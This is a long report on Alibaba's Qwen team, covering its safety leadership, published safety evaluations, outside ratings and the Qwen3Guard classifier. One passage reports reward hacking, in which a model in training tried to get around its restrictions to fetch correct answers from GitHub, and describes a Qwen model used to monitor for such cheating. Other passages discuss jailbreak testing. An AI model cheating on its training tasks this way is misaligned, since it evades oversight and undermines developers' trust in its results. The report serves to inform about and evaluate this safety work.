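# Safety leadership and published safety work in Alibaba's Qwen team

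## The people responsible for safety in the Qwen team

Qwen is a family of artificial intelligence models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, which launched the first of them in April 2023 under the name Tongyi Qianwen. The main ones are large language models, which read and write text, and others handle images, speech, video or computer code. Alibaba lets anyone download most of them. By September 2026, according to Alibaba, it had released more than 460 models for download, users had downloaded Qwen models over three billion times, and outside developers had built more than 300,000 variants. The figures come from a conference speech covered by the Chinese technology blog 字母榜 in *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026). The newest large model, Qwen4-Max, came out on 16 November 2026, according to *阿里千问辟谣Qwen后训练负责人离职* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网.

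Alibaba's Qwen team is small for its output. In *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, Cheng put its core at slightly more than 100 people in March 2026, or a few hundred including neighbouring teams. The comparable team at ByteDance reportedly had close to 2,000. A group of 100 that releases models at this pace has little room for a large safety department of its own, and most of the public information about who is responsible for safety at Qwen concerns people who also had other jobs.

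### Where safety work happens in a model team

A language model's parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. The developer cannot recall them after release, and a user with modest equipment can retrain the model so that it no longer declines harmful requests. *CARE* (2025), a paper on a safety method discussed later in this section, links to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Uncensored, a copy of a Qwen model on the file-sharing site Hugging Face. Deciding whether to release weights is therefore a safety decision, no matter who makes it or why.

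Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, it learns from vast amounts of raw text. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse harmful requests, such as for directions on making a bomb. Much post-training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs, a program or another model scores them, and the developers adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The people who design the scoring decide how the model balances caution against helpfulness.

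The Qwen team also works on safety outside the model. In 2025 it published a guard model, Qwen3Guard. A guard model is a separate model that labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, so that a chatbot's operator can block the unsafe ones. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such external filters from the safety that training builds into a model. The two overlap in practice because a guard model's labels can be used as scores in reinforcement learning. The most important people for safety at Qwen are therefore the person who runs post-training, the people who build the guard model, and the executive who approves releases.

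### The chain of command under Lin Junyang

Lin Junyang was Qwen's technical lead for most of its existence. He studied linguistics at Peking University and joined Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, in 2019. According to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026), in late 2022 Alibaba moved the institute's language and vision teams into its cloud division, created a new unit called Tongyi Lab, and put Lin in charge of the Qwen project. Cheng also dates Lin's leadership to 2022, but says he took over when an earlier technical head, Zhou Chang, left. Caixin dates Zhou's move to ByteDance to 2024, so the two men's responsibilities may have overlapped for a while.

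Lin reported to Zhou Jingren, who was both chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud and head of Tongyi Lab. Under Lin, post-training was run by Yu Bowen, who had joined DAMO Academy in 2022 straight after a doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Liu Dayiheng led reinforcement learning and Hui Binyuan led the coding models. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* (2026), an English account of reporting by the Chinese outlets LatePost and 36Kr, lists these posts. The team also had its own pre-training and infrastructure groups, so Lin oversaw almost every step in making a model.

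This structure suggests that Yu's group was responsible for training Qwen models to decline harmful requests, and that Yu answered for that work to Lin, who answered to Zhou Jingren. Geopolitechs and Cheng both name the heads of several other functions, but neither names a head of safety. Their articles were about a resignation and would not necessarily list every post, so the omission is only weak evidence that no such post existed.

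Press accounts differ on who decided to publish the weights. Insiders told Caixin that Zhou Jingren set the open-source strategy and that Lin did not set it alone. Former members of Alibaba's model team told 36Kr, in the article that Cheng adapted, that the early commitment owed much to Zhou Chang and Lin, who pushed for it. All of these sources are anonymous. Both accounts can be true if Zhou Chang and Lin argued for release and Zhou Jingren had the authority to approve it. The reported motives were to draw developers to Alibaba Cloud with free models and to use their feedback to improve the next version.

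Lin was the public face of Qwen, active on social media and at conferences, but the views reporters attribute to him are mostly about engineering and competition. He argued repeatedly that pre-training, post-training and infrastructure staff should work as one group. According to Caixin's digest of an industry forum in January 2026, he discussed reinforcement learning and systems that learn on their own, and put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within three to five years at about 20%. He also suggested that future systems might act without waiting for a human prompt. This touches on safety, because a system that starts tasks by itself can cause damage through actions nobody requested, but the digest presents it as a technology forecast.

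### The names on the Qwen3Guard report

The most concrete public evidence of who did safety work at Qwen is the author list of the Qwen3Guard report. The title page credits only "Qwen Team", but near the end the report lists ten core contributors and 33 others, without stating what anyone did. In the order listed and with given names first, the first six core contributors are Haiquan Zhao, Chenhan Yuan, Fei Huang, Xiaomeng Hu, Yichang Zhang and An Yang. The last four are Bowen Yu, Dayiheng Liu, Jingren Zhou and Junyang Lin.

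Unlike the other 33 names, these ten are not in alphabetical order, so their order is probably deliberate. Computer science papers usually list the people who did most of the hands-on work first and their seniors last. This list fits that custom, since its last four names are the head of post-training, the head of reinforcement learning, the head of Tongyi Lab and the technical lead of Qwen. Zhao, Yuan, Huang and Hu are therefore the people most likely to have built the classifier.

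Seven of the ten names also appear on the first Qwen technical report, from 2023, which Zhao and colleagues cite with its full author list. The three missing are Zhao, Yuan and Hu. Matching by name can produce errors, especially with a common name like Fei Huang. Still, the overlap suggests that Alibaba built Qwen3Guard within the team that makes the main models, with some later arrivals doing much of the work, rather than commissioning it from a separate department.

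At least one of those later arrivals seems to have an interest in safety research that goes beyond labelling content. Zhao and colleagues combine their classifier with the method in *CARE*, which they cite as "Hu et al.", and the surname matches Xiaomeng Hu's. *CARE* is about making a deployed model safer. In its pilot study, applying safety corrections uniformly to every answer worked poorly, so it proposes leaving most answers alone and intervening only when a monitor detects harmful text in a draft. The system then deletes back to an earlier point and has the model write a criticism of its own draft before continuing.

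None of this evidence, including the author lists, shows who chose to count "politically sensitive topics" as a category of harm, or who would decide whether a bad safety result should delay a release. Zhou Jingren, the head of the laboratory, may be listed as an author because he regularly supervised the work, because he approved staff and computing time, or as a courtesy.

The same caution applies to the opinions in the text. In their conclusion, the authors write that Qwen3Guard "is not a complete solution" and that they hope to build systems "inherently aligned with human values". They promise further work on safety within the models and on ways to intervene while a model is answering. Lin is one of 43 authors, so these statements are a better guide to the team's position than to his own.

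### The upheaval of March 2026

Lin, the Qwen team's technical lead, submitted his resignation on the afternoon of 3 March 2026. Shortly after midnight he announced it on the social network X, writing "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen", and gave no reason. Yu Bowen, who headed the training stage in which models learn to refuse, resigned on 4 March, according to Caixin's *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026). Hui Binyuan, the head of the team's coding models, had already left for Meta in January.

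The reported reasons come almost entirely from unnamed sources. According to LatePost and 36Kr reporting relayed by Geopolitechs, Tongyi Lab planned to split the Qwen team into units for pre-training, post-training, visual understanding and image generation, and to merge these with other teams in the lab. Lin would have kept a smaller role, and the arrangement contradicted his view of how to build models. For safety, the plan meant that post-training staff would no longer report to the person responsible for the whole model.

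Lu (2026), in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, gives another explanation for Lin's departure, based on a single source. Alibaba sometimes assigns several teams to the same important problem, and by this account Lin had been competing with Steven Hoi, a former professor at Singapore Management University who also reported to Zhou Jingren. Zhou Hao, a researcher from Google DeepMind, had just arrived as a third contender. The evidence for the planned break-up is stronger, because two outlets reported it independently and Alibaba's chief people officer, Jiang Fang, acknowledged to staff that the company had communicated an organisational change badly. The two explanations could both be true, since in each Zhou Jingren was placing other leaders alongside Lin.

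Jiang spoke at an emergency meeting on 4 March, where Liu Dayiheng represented the Qwen staff. Liu and his colleagues pressed the executives on the restructuring, Zhou Hao's arrival, the direction of the models and the shortage of computing power. Management replied that it was expanding the team. The next day Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, wrote in an internal email that the company would keep its open-source strategy. Cheng's and Geopolitechs's accounts of the meeting do not mention safety.

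### From Tongyi Lab to Token Foundry

Zhou Jingren took over as interim head of Qwen. Liu ran pre-training and, temporarily, post-training and coding, according to LatePost reporting cited in 杨 (2026), *消息称刘大一恒将出任阿里千问大模型新负责人*. This seems to conflict with early March reports that Zhou Hao would succeed Yu in post-training. But 36Kr found that Zhou Hao's formal role was still under discussion on 4 March, so Liu probably ran post-training until Alibaba settled it.

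Alibaba then rearranged the levels above the team three times in three months, according to *阿里巴巴首席科学家周靖人离职？* (林, 2026), a newspaper report on Zhou Jingren's career. On 16 March, Tongyi Lab became one of five units in a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub, directly under Wu. On 8 April, Wu turned the lab into a full business division headed by Zhou, who gave up his post as technology chief of Alibaba Cloud. On 8 June, Alibaba merged that division with Future Life Lab, a group from its shopping business that made video models, to form Token Foundry.

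Chen (2026) reported in *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape*, citing people familiar with the matter, that Wu runs Token Foundry himself. Zhou Jingren became chief scientist of Alibaba and head of a new institute for long-range AI research. On 14 June, Alibaba denied rumours that he had resigned. He kept a high rank, but the Qwen team no longer reported to the chief executive through him. Final decisions on Qwen releases, including on any safety objections, are now made closer to the person who is also responsible for Alibaba's AI revenue. Chen writes that the merger was meant to speed up commercialisation and create a single AI strategy across the company.

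Lin started a company called Pragmatik Labs, as China Daily reported on 13 August in *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026). The company aims to build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for both the digital and the physical world. The self-published blog 字母榜 puts its valuation at about $2 billion after a first funding round, with roughly $100 million each from the investors Gaorong and HongShan and a smaller sum from Tencent, though these figures should be treated with some caution given their source.

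### Who runs Qwen now

In September 2026 Alibaba appointed Liu Dayiheng as permanent head of the Qwen team, which had been without one. The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* reported the appointment, citing two employees, and Liu appeared on stage in that role on 22 September at Alibaba's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou. He holds a doctorate from Sichuan University, joined Alibaba in 2021 and has worked on the language models since the first generation. He is also credited as one of the ten core contributors to Qwen3Guard, a piece of safety research.

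His first speech gives some idea of his priorities. 字母榜 sorts the plan he presented into five areas: models that improve themselves; new model architectures; a single model for text, images and sound; continued open release; and models that run on phones and other devices. Safety is not among them, an omission most noticeable next to self-improvement. Liu said that Qwen3.8-Max had spent more than a month setting up training runs, making training data and designing experiments with almost no human involvement, and had completed 33 useful rounds of revision. He added that the team was only beginning to use such methods. The blog's summary may leave things out, and companies seldom discuss risk in product presentations.

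Zhou Hao leads post-training at Qwen. His position became public when an online publisher claimed in November that he had left. TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026) reported that the Qwen team denied the claim on 27 November and announced that it would sue. Zhou Hao had earlier worked at Meta and at Google DeepMind, where he co-led work on factual accuracy in the applications of the first Gemini model. Keeping a model from stating falsehoods is related to keeping it from giving harmful help, and teams work on both in post-training. According to his LinkedIn profile, his later work at DeepMind was on reinforcement learning for tasks with many steps.

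Of the ten core contributors to Qwen3Guard, Lin and Yu have left Alibaba, Zhou Jingren has moved to the research institute, and Liu leads the team. The position of the other six, including all four people who probably built the classifier, is less clear. Several younger researchers reportedly handed in their notice on the day of Lin's announcement, but Cheng does not name them. The April 2026 technical report for Qwen3.5-Omni, a model for text, sound and images, credits Haiquan Zhao, Qwen3Guard's first-named author. This suggests that Zhao stayed on after the March departures, though such credits often cover work from months before.

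## What each Qwen generation has said about safety, and outside ratings

When the Qwen team released Qwen2 in 2024, it published a table showing how often the model gave harmful answers. The technical reports for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 contain no such table, and neither do the launch documents for Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max, although the models became far more capable. Outside tests suggest that Qwen models decline harmful requests fairly well, but Alibaba gets some of the lowest grades among large developers for what it tells the public about safety.

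### Safety training up to Qwen2

The first Qwen technical report, from 2023, discusses safety briefly, as a matter of training data. The team added examples about violence, bias and pornography to the data it used to teach the model to follow instructions.

*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account. The team first trained the model on more than 500,000 sample instructions with good answers, covering safety as well as subjects such as coding and mathematics. For some of the safety material, they borrowed a method called constitutional AI. They compiled principles on what to do and what to avoid, then had a language model write some answers that followed the principles and others that broke them. They used the good answers as examples for the model to imitate, and the pairs of good and bad answers as preference data.

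The team then trained Qwen2 on the preference data using direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. In a further round, Qwen2 wrote several new answers to each prompt, a separate reward model picked the best and the worst, and the team trained on those pairs too. This kind of training can make a model worse at other tasks, an effect researchers call the alignment tax, and the team used a special optimiser to limit it. The report does not include the principles, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what the team taught Qwen2 to refuse.

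### Qwen2's safety test

To test the result, Yang and colleagues collected prompts on four subjects, in several languages, that tend to "jailbreak" models, or get around their training to refuse. They gave the prompts to Qwen2-72B-Instruct, the largest Qwen2 model, and to two competitors: OpenAI's GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The table gives the percentage of responses that were harmful.

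| Subject | Qwen2-72B | GPT-4 | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 22.91 | 23.63 | 33.82 |
| Privacy | 2.47 | 3.37 | 15.03 |
| Fraud | 2.41 | 3.40 | 8.49 |
| Illegal behaviour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.87 |

Yang and colleagues concluded that Qwen2 did better than GPT-4 on safety and much better than Mixtral. They also saw "still much room" for improvement, especially on pornography, which they called hard to classify even for humans. In its publicity for Qwen2, Alibaba claimed "good performance in safety and responsibility", citing fraud and privacy but not pornography.

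The Qwen team's launch post, published before the report, gives earlier results by language. Its averages for pornography were 27% for GPT-4, 39% for Mixtral and 31% for Qwen2, which put Qwen2 behind GPT-4 instead of slightly ahead, as in the report. The team therefore claimed less in the post, judging the two models comparable after a significance test. In a note added in July 2024, the team tells readers to trust the report where its results for these models differ from the post's, but doesn't explain the differences. Since GPT-4's figure changed too, the team probably changed the prompts, the grading or the way it averaged the languages.

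The averages also combine very different results across languages. In English, 63% of Qwen2's responses to the pornography prompts were harmful, compared with 37% of GPT-4's. In Chinese, the figures were 53% and 43%. In French, Qwen2's rate was only 7%. The team had translated the prompts from an existing jailbreak collection, and a trick that depends on exact wording may stop working in translation. If so, the low rates in some languages reflect a weaker attack, and the English and Chinese figures better indicate how the model handled a determined user.

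Neither document gives the number of prompts. Most of the percentages in the launch post are multiples of about 3.3, which 30 prompts per subject in each language would produce. Across nine languages, that is about 270 prompts per subject. If the report used a similar number, Qwen2's lead over GPT-4 on pornography was about two responses, far too few to rank the models. The gap between Qwen2 and Mixtral is large enough to be real.

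Other gaps matter as much as the sample size. Yang and colleagues do not state whether people or a model judged the responses, or what counted as harmful. The choice of judge would matter most for pornography, which they say humans find hard to define. They give no results for the four smaller Qwen2 models, the ones people can run on ordinary equipment, and do not report how often Qwen2 refused harmless requests. They left out Meta's Llama-3, then the leading open-weight competitor, because they found that it handled prompts in other languages poorly. They also mention red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but give no separate results from it.

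Even so, the table named competitors, included an unflattering number and came with an admission of weakness.

### Qwen2.5 and Qwen3

The Qwen2.5 report, from late 2024, mentions safety in its account of the reward model used in reinforcement learning. The six criteria for labelling the answers used to train that model were truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and freedom from bias. The report has no results on how well the finished models met the harmlessness criterion.

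For Qwen3, in 2025, the team moved part of its safety work to an earlier stage, the preparation of training text. It built a system to label more than 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of raw text, and used the labels, which included safety, subject and educational value, to filter and mix the text. Removing dangerous material before training can have a more lasting effect than teaching a model to refuse, because a user who disables the refusals still cannot get information the model never learned. It is unknown whether Qwen3 benefited in this way, because the team did not publish what it counted as unsafe or how much it removed.

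Graders at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) raised the same problem. The center's *Alibaba Transparency Report* quotes the passage on safety labels and gives Alibaba no points for it, because the description lacks specific methods and purposes. Alibaba earned three points on the first 16 questions, which all concern training data and are worth one point each. It earned two for naming the sources and purposes of its machine-generated data and one for disclosing how much data it used.

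The team published its most detailed safety measurements from this period in a separate report on its guard model, Qwen3Guard, which it released in September 2025. The measurements cover that classifier and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a small model trained with it, but not how the largest Qwen3 models behaved on their own.

### The 2026 releases

In 2026 the Qwen team turned from chatbots to agents, which use software tools and work through long tasks with little supervision. Its documentation also changed. As of late August, the team's page on the code-sharing site GitHub listed launch posts, rather than technical reports, as the recommended references for Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8. The page's short summaries describe Qwen3.5, released in February, as a more efficient model trained on text and images together, and Qwen3.6, released in April, as a more stable model with better coding. Neither summary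 mentions safety, though summaries this short leave out a great deal.

Qwen3.7-Max followed in May as a closed model, available only through Alibaba's own services. The launch post, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7*, describes the model working alone for about 35 hours to speed up a piece of software, making 1,158 tool calls. The post contains no test of how the model responds to harmful requests or whether it exceeds its permissions when doing so would help it complete a task. Its section on reward hacking is the closest thing to safety research in the Qwen team's flagship launch documents of that year.

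Reward hacking happens when a model in reinforcement learning finds a way to score well without doing the task. In the Qwen team's example, a model training on software problems tried to get around its restrictions and fetch the correct answers from GitHub. This matters for safety because the training then rewards cheating, and the model may also cheat in real work. The team assigned Qwen3.7-Max to look for such behaviour in records of training runs. Over more than 80 hours, it replayed the records, proposed rules for recognising cheating, searched for counterexamples and revised the rules. It added 13 rules and flagged 1,618 cases.

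Alibaba Cloud calls the flagging accurate but does not report the number of false alarms or estimate how many cases the system missed. It also does not report how often the finished model cheats. Because the monitor is itself a Qwen model, it may miss the same tricks that the Qwen model in training has learned to treat as normal. In the post, Alibaba Cloud promises a technical report on how the team scaled up its training environments, but not on reward hacking.

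Missing safety results matter most for Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters and is the first model in Alibaba's top "Max" class whose weights anyone can download. In its launch announcement of 3 August, Alibaba (2026) described the model running a software project for 16 days without human intervention, but did not mention safety. The weights followed on 12 August with a model card, the short document that accompanies a model's files. The Qwen team's card lists results on 31 benchmarks for coding, office work, law, finance, health and general knowledge. None measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks or can help with weapons or cyberattacks. The card has no safety section and does not describe any red teaming.

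Alibaba cannot recall weights once they are downloaded, so the nine days between the launch and the release of the weights were its last chance to publish test results while it still controlled every copy. The team may well have run tests privately, but outsiders have no results to examine.

In September, Alibaba released an updated version of the model with further post-training for coding and office tasks. Such training can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals, so each update is a reason to repeat safety tests. TechNode's short report on the release gives a new coding score but no safety result.

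### The AI Safety Index

The best-known outside rating of Alibaba's safety practices comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. In December 2025, its *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Alibaba Cloud a D-, the lowest grade among eight companies. In July 2026, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Alibaba another D- but ranked it sixth of nine. Alibaba's score had fallen slightly, but xAI's and DeepSeek's had fallen further, and Mistral entered the index in last place.

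The institute's staff collect evidence on each company, mostly from public documents, and sort it into 37 indicators in six areas. They also send each company a survey. A panel of outside experts, seven in July, then assigns letter grades in the areas they know, using a fixed standard rather than comparing companies with each other. Each expert decides how to weight the indicators within an area. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the areas to get a score between 0 and 4.3. Alibaba did not answer the survey for either edition. Five companies did each time, including Z.ai, another Chinese developer.

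| Area | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | F |
| Current harms | D+ | C- |
| Safety frameworks | F | D- |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | D- |
| Information sharing | D+ | D |
| Overall | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |

The drop of 0.11 points means little, because two experts left the panel between the editions, another joined, and the institute added two indicators. The differences between areas are more informative. Alibaba's best grade in July was for current harms, which includes safety benchmark scores, and reviewers called its benchmark results stronger than expected. They also credited it with "transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity", meaning openness about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. The post on reward hacking fits that description and appeared before the evidence deadline,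 but the institute does not name it as the reason.

Alibaba failed on risk assessment because the panel had almost nothing to assess. This area covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and outside checks on those tests. For the model the institute lists as Qwen 3.5 Max, the entries for biological and chemical risk and for cybersecurity both read "Not Mentioned". The entries for DeepSeek and Mistral were the same. OpenAI had published results for its GPT-5.5 on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments and on simulated attacks against 15 computer networks.

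Alibaba has no safety framework, which is a public document committing a developer to particular safeguards if its models reach particular levels of danger. Its D- in this area reflects general commitments it has signed and its dedicated safety team. The institute describes two layers of safety staff, with one group working on the Qwen models and another in Alibaba's security department. This is better evidence of organised safety work than the press coverage of the Qwen team, which named no head of safety. The governance grade partly concerns the wider company, since reviewers cited retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault.

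The institute acknowledges the main objection to its method, which is that when a company publishes little, outsiders cannot distinguish poor safety work from good work kept private. The F is therefore a reliable measure of what Alibaba has shown the public, but much weaker evidence of what its staff have done. Alibaba could have reduced this uncertainty by answering the survey.

### Why refusals and disclosure diverge

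On HELM AIR, a Stanford benchmark of requests that government regulations and company policies prohibit, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 0.79 out of 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.93. Yet in December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Alibaba a D-. These results are compatible because most of the institute's index depends on what a company discloses, whereas anyone with access to a model can send it harmful requests and count the refusals, even if its developer has published nothing about safety.

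Chinese regulation helps explain why Alibaba does better on refusals. According to the institute's summary of the rules, companies offering AI services in China must register their algorithms with the authorities, complete security assessments before launch and meet requirements on what their models refuse. A national technical standard specifies how to do the assessments. A company can satisfy these rules by training its models to refuse and reporting to the regulator, without publishing anything. No binding national rule in China requires tests for the extreme risks that the index emphasises. The reviewers concluded that Alibaba's rating mostly reflected this legal environment rather than the company's leadership on safety.

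A good refusal score is also less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because users can train the refusals away. Safety then depends on the model's knowledge and capabilities. Measuring those requires dangerous-capability tests, for which the institute found no published results. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would also get a perfect score on refusal tests.

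Alibaba describes its safety practices on a corporate web page, *Model Governance*. The page lists six principles, including safety and controllability, and includes safety evaluation as a stage of model development, but it contains no test results. Alibaba bans the use of Qwen for purposes including fraud, violence, invasion of privacy and the exploitation of children, and tells users to have a qualified professional review high-risk decisions. It enforces these rules through automated checks, human reviewers and user reports. It can also restrict or close an offender's account, but people running a downloaded copy of Qwen3.8 on their own computers don't need an account.

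## How Qwen3Guard classifies prompts and responses

An operator who runs a downloaded Qwen model can still filter its prompts and responses. The Qwen team released a filter for this, Qwen3Guard, on 23 September 2025, and published the technical report in October. It is the first guard model in the Qwen family, according to Qwen's launch post. Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and covers 119 languages and dialects. Anyone can use and alter it under the Apache 2.0 licence, including in commercial products, and Alibaba Cloud also offers it through a paid security service. The smallest version had about 1.3 million downloads in one month in mid-2026, according to Qwen's model card.

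Developers of guard models follow different policies on what counts as harmful, and a verdict of only safe or unsafe gives an operator no way to adjust the policy. To address this, the Qwen team added a third verdict, "controversial", to Qwen3Guard-Gen, the version that classifies a whole prompt or response. Most open guard models also can't classify a response until it is finished, but chatbots display their answers as they generate them, so a user may read harmful text before the filter acts. The team built Qwen3Guard-Stream to address this delay.

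### Three verdicts and nine categories

Qwen3Guard-Gen is a language model that writes its verdict in a fixed format. The first line labels the text safe, controversial or unsafe, and the second names any categories of harm. For a response, a third line records whether the assistant refused the request. In the model card's example, a question about making a bomb is unsafe and falls under "Violent". A reply declining to answer is safe, has no category and counts as a refusal.

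Qwen3Guard labels content unsafe if it is harmful in most settings, and controversial if its harmfulness depends on context or if the operators of an adult fiction site and a homework helper might reasonably disagree about it. Operators can treat controversial content as unsafe by using strict mode, or as safe by using loose mode.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Violent | Instructions for violence or weapons; depictions of violence |
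| Non-violent illegal acts | Help with crimes such as hacking, theft or making drugs |
| Sexual content or sexual acts | Sexual imagery, references and descriptions |
| Personally identifiable information | Unauthorised disclosure of addresses, medical records, passwords and the like |
| Suicide and self-harm | Encouragement or methods |
| Unethical acts | Discrimination, insults, harassment, extremism and other immoral content |
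| Politically sensitive topics | Certain false claims about governments, history or public figures |
| Copyright violation | Unauthorised copying of protected works |
| Jailbreak | Attempts to override a model's instructions (prompts only) |

The jailbreak category applies only to prompts because jailbreak attempts are made in the prompt. If an attempt succeeds, Qwen3Guard-Gen should classify the response by the harm it contains.

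Operators can choose a mode but cannot add their own categories. A bank that wanted to block unlicensed investment advice, for example, would need another tool or further training. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark paper that compares guard models, lists custom categories as a missing feature and notes that Qwen3Guard does not explain its verdicts.

### Political content

Qwen3Guard defines the category "Politically Sensitive Topics" more narrowly than the name suggests. It covers the "deliberate creation or spread of false information" about history, public figures or a government's conduct, if the information is "demonstrably untrue" and could mislead the public or harm society. Accurate criticism of a government is safe under this definition.

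However, the classifier may not follow the definition closely. With each item, Qwen3Guard-Gen receives instructions that name the categories but don't define them, so it learned what counts as politically sensitive from its training examples, which the team has not published.

Chinese law gives Alibaba a reason to interpret the category broadly. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. None of these grounds requires the content to be false. In experiments on ten language models, Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. Chinese models also refused more often when a request would help people organise,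 even in peaceful support of the government. The experiments tested chat models rather than Qwen3Guard, and Liu and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the effect of regulation from the effects of training data and other choices by developers.

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) provide more direct evidence in *TWGuard*, which tested guard models on 665 prompts from Taiwanese sources, about a fifth of them unsafe. In strict mode, the 8B Qwen3Guard-Gen raised 21 false alarms, and 18 involved politics. One prompt asked a chatbot to speak as Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine and what it meant for Taiwan. Chu and colleagues, who work for the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom, saw a "broader political sensitivity threshold" than Taiwanese users would expect.

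A request for a neutral statement is not disinformation, so in this case the classifier went beyond its written policy. The sample is small, and Chu and colleagues were promoting their own guard model. They found that the false alarm rate was three times as high in strict mode as in loose mode, so about two-thirds of the 21 prompts must have been labelled controversial rather than unsafe. An operator in Taiwan could avoid most of these errors by switching to loose mode.

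Chinese content rules may have led the team to include the category, but this is an inference. The team said it aimed to cover "widely recognized societal and ethical safety concerns", and its policy does not mention any law.

### How the team trained Qwen3Guard-Gen

The team started from Qwen3 models that could already follow instructions and trained them on 1.19 million labelled examples, about 41% of them prompts and 59% responses. Chinese made up 27% of the data and English 22%. The team wrote or collected some of the data in a few languages, then translated it into 15 more with Alibaba's translation model. For most of the 119 languages, the classifier therefore relies on what Qwen3 had already learned about the language.

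To get enough prompts, the team divided its policy into fine-grained topics, collected a few examples for each, and had language models write more. It also created pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, such as a question about making a cake and one about making a bomb. Without them, a classifier might learn to treat the phrase "how to make" as a sign of danger.

Unsafe responses were harder to obtain because models with safety training seldom write them. The team therefore used base models, which have not gone through post-training. It also collected thinking content, the reasoning text that some models write before an answer, from Qwen and DeepSeek models.

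Several Qwen models then labelled the examples by vote. On a small set of examples that people had also labelled, the models' safety labels agreed well with the human ones, with an F1 score above 90 out of 100. However, the classifier learned mostly from other Qwen models' labels, so it may make the same mistakes.

Few examples were clearly controversial, so the team needed another way to find them. In early experiments it had noticed that the mix of training data shifts a classifier's tolerance. When it doubled the share of safe examples, the classifier began to pass borderline items that it had previously flagged. The team used this effect as follows:

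1. It split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. It trained two sets of classifiers on half A, one skewed towards flagging too much and the other towards flagging too little.
3. It ran both on half B and labelled an item controversial wherever their verdicts conflicted.
4. It repeated the process with the halves swapped, so that no classifier labelled examples it had trained on.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contradicts itself on the second step. It says that more safe examples make a classifier permissive, but also that the "Strict" classifier, which tends to answer "unsafe", was trained with extra safe examples and the "Loose" one with extra unsafe examples. The report probably swaps the two descriptions. The mistake would not change the final labels, which depend only on where the classifiers disagree, but anyone repeating the work would have to find out which description is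 correct.

In practice, this procedure labels items "controversial" when they are near the boundary between safe and unsafe set by Qwen's own classifiers. A topic that people argue about fiercely would not get the label if both classifiers rated it the same way.

Finally, the team used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to correct label errors, again working on one half of the data at a time. This raised average scores by about half a point to one point.

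### Benchmark results

The team measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of unsafe items caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guard model that catches 80 of 100 unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 20 safe ones has 80% precision, 80% recall and an F1 score of 80.

The team reports that the 8B model averages 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks, three points above the best competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. According to a note under the results, this average uses the better of the two modes' scores on each benchmark. The table lists each mode's scores separately, with averages calculated from them.

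| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

Qwen3Guard scores slightly below PolyGuard when it uses the same mode, strict or loose, on all seven benchmarks. Its reported lead comes from using loose mode on the first two and strict mode on the other five, a choice made with the correct answers already known. PolyGuard had only one setting, so its results couldn't be improved this way.

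Qwen3Guard's lead on English responses is more solid. Using strict mode on every test, the 8B model averages 83.6 and even the 0.6B model averages 81.6, against 79.9 for WildGuard, the best competitor. On the team's own test of thinking content, which is included in the set, the 8B model scored 84.0 and PolyGuard 81.1. That gap is smaller than the team's phrase "significantly outperforms" suggests.

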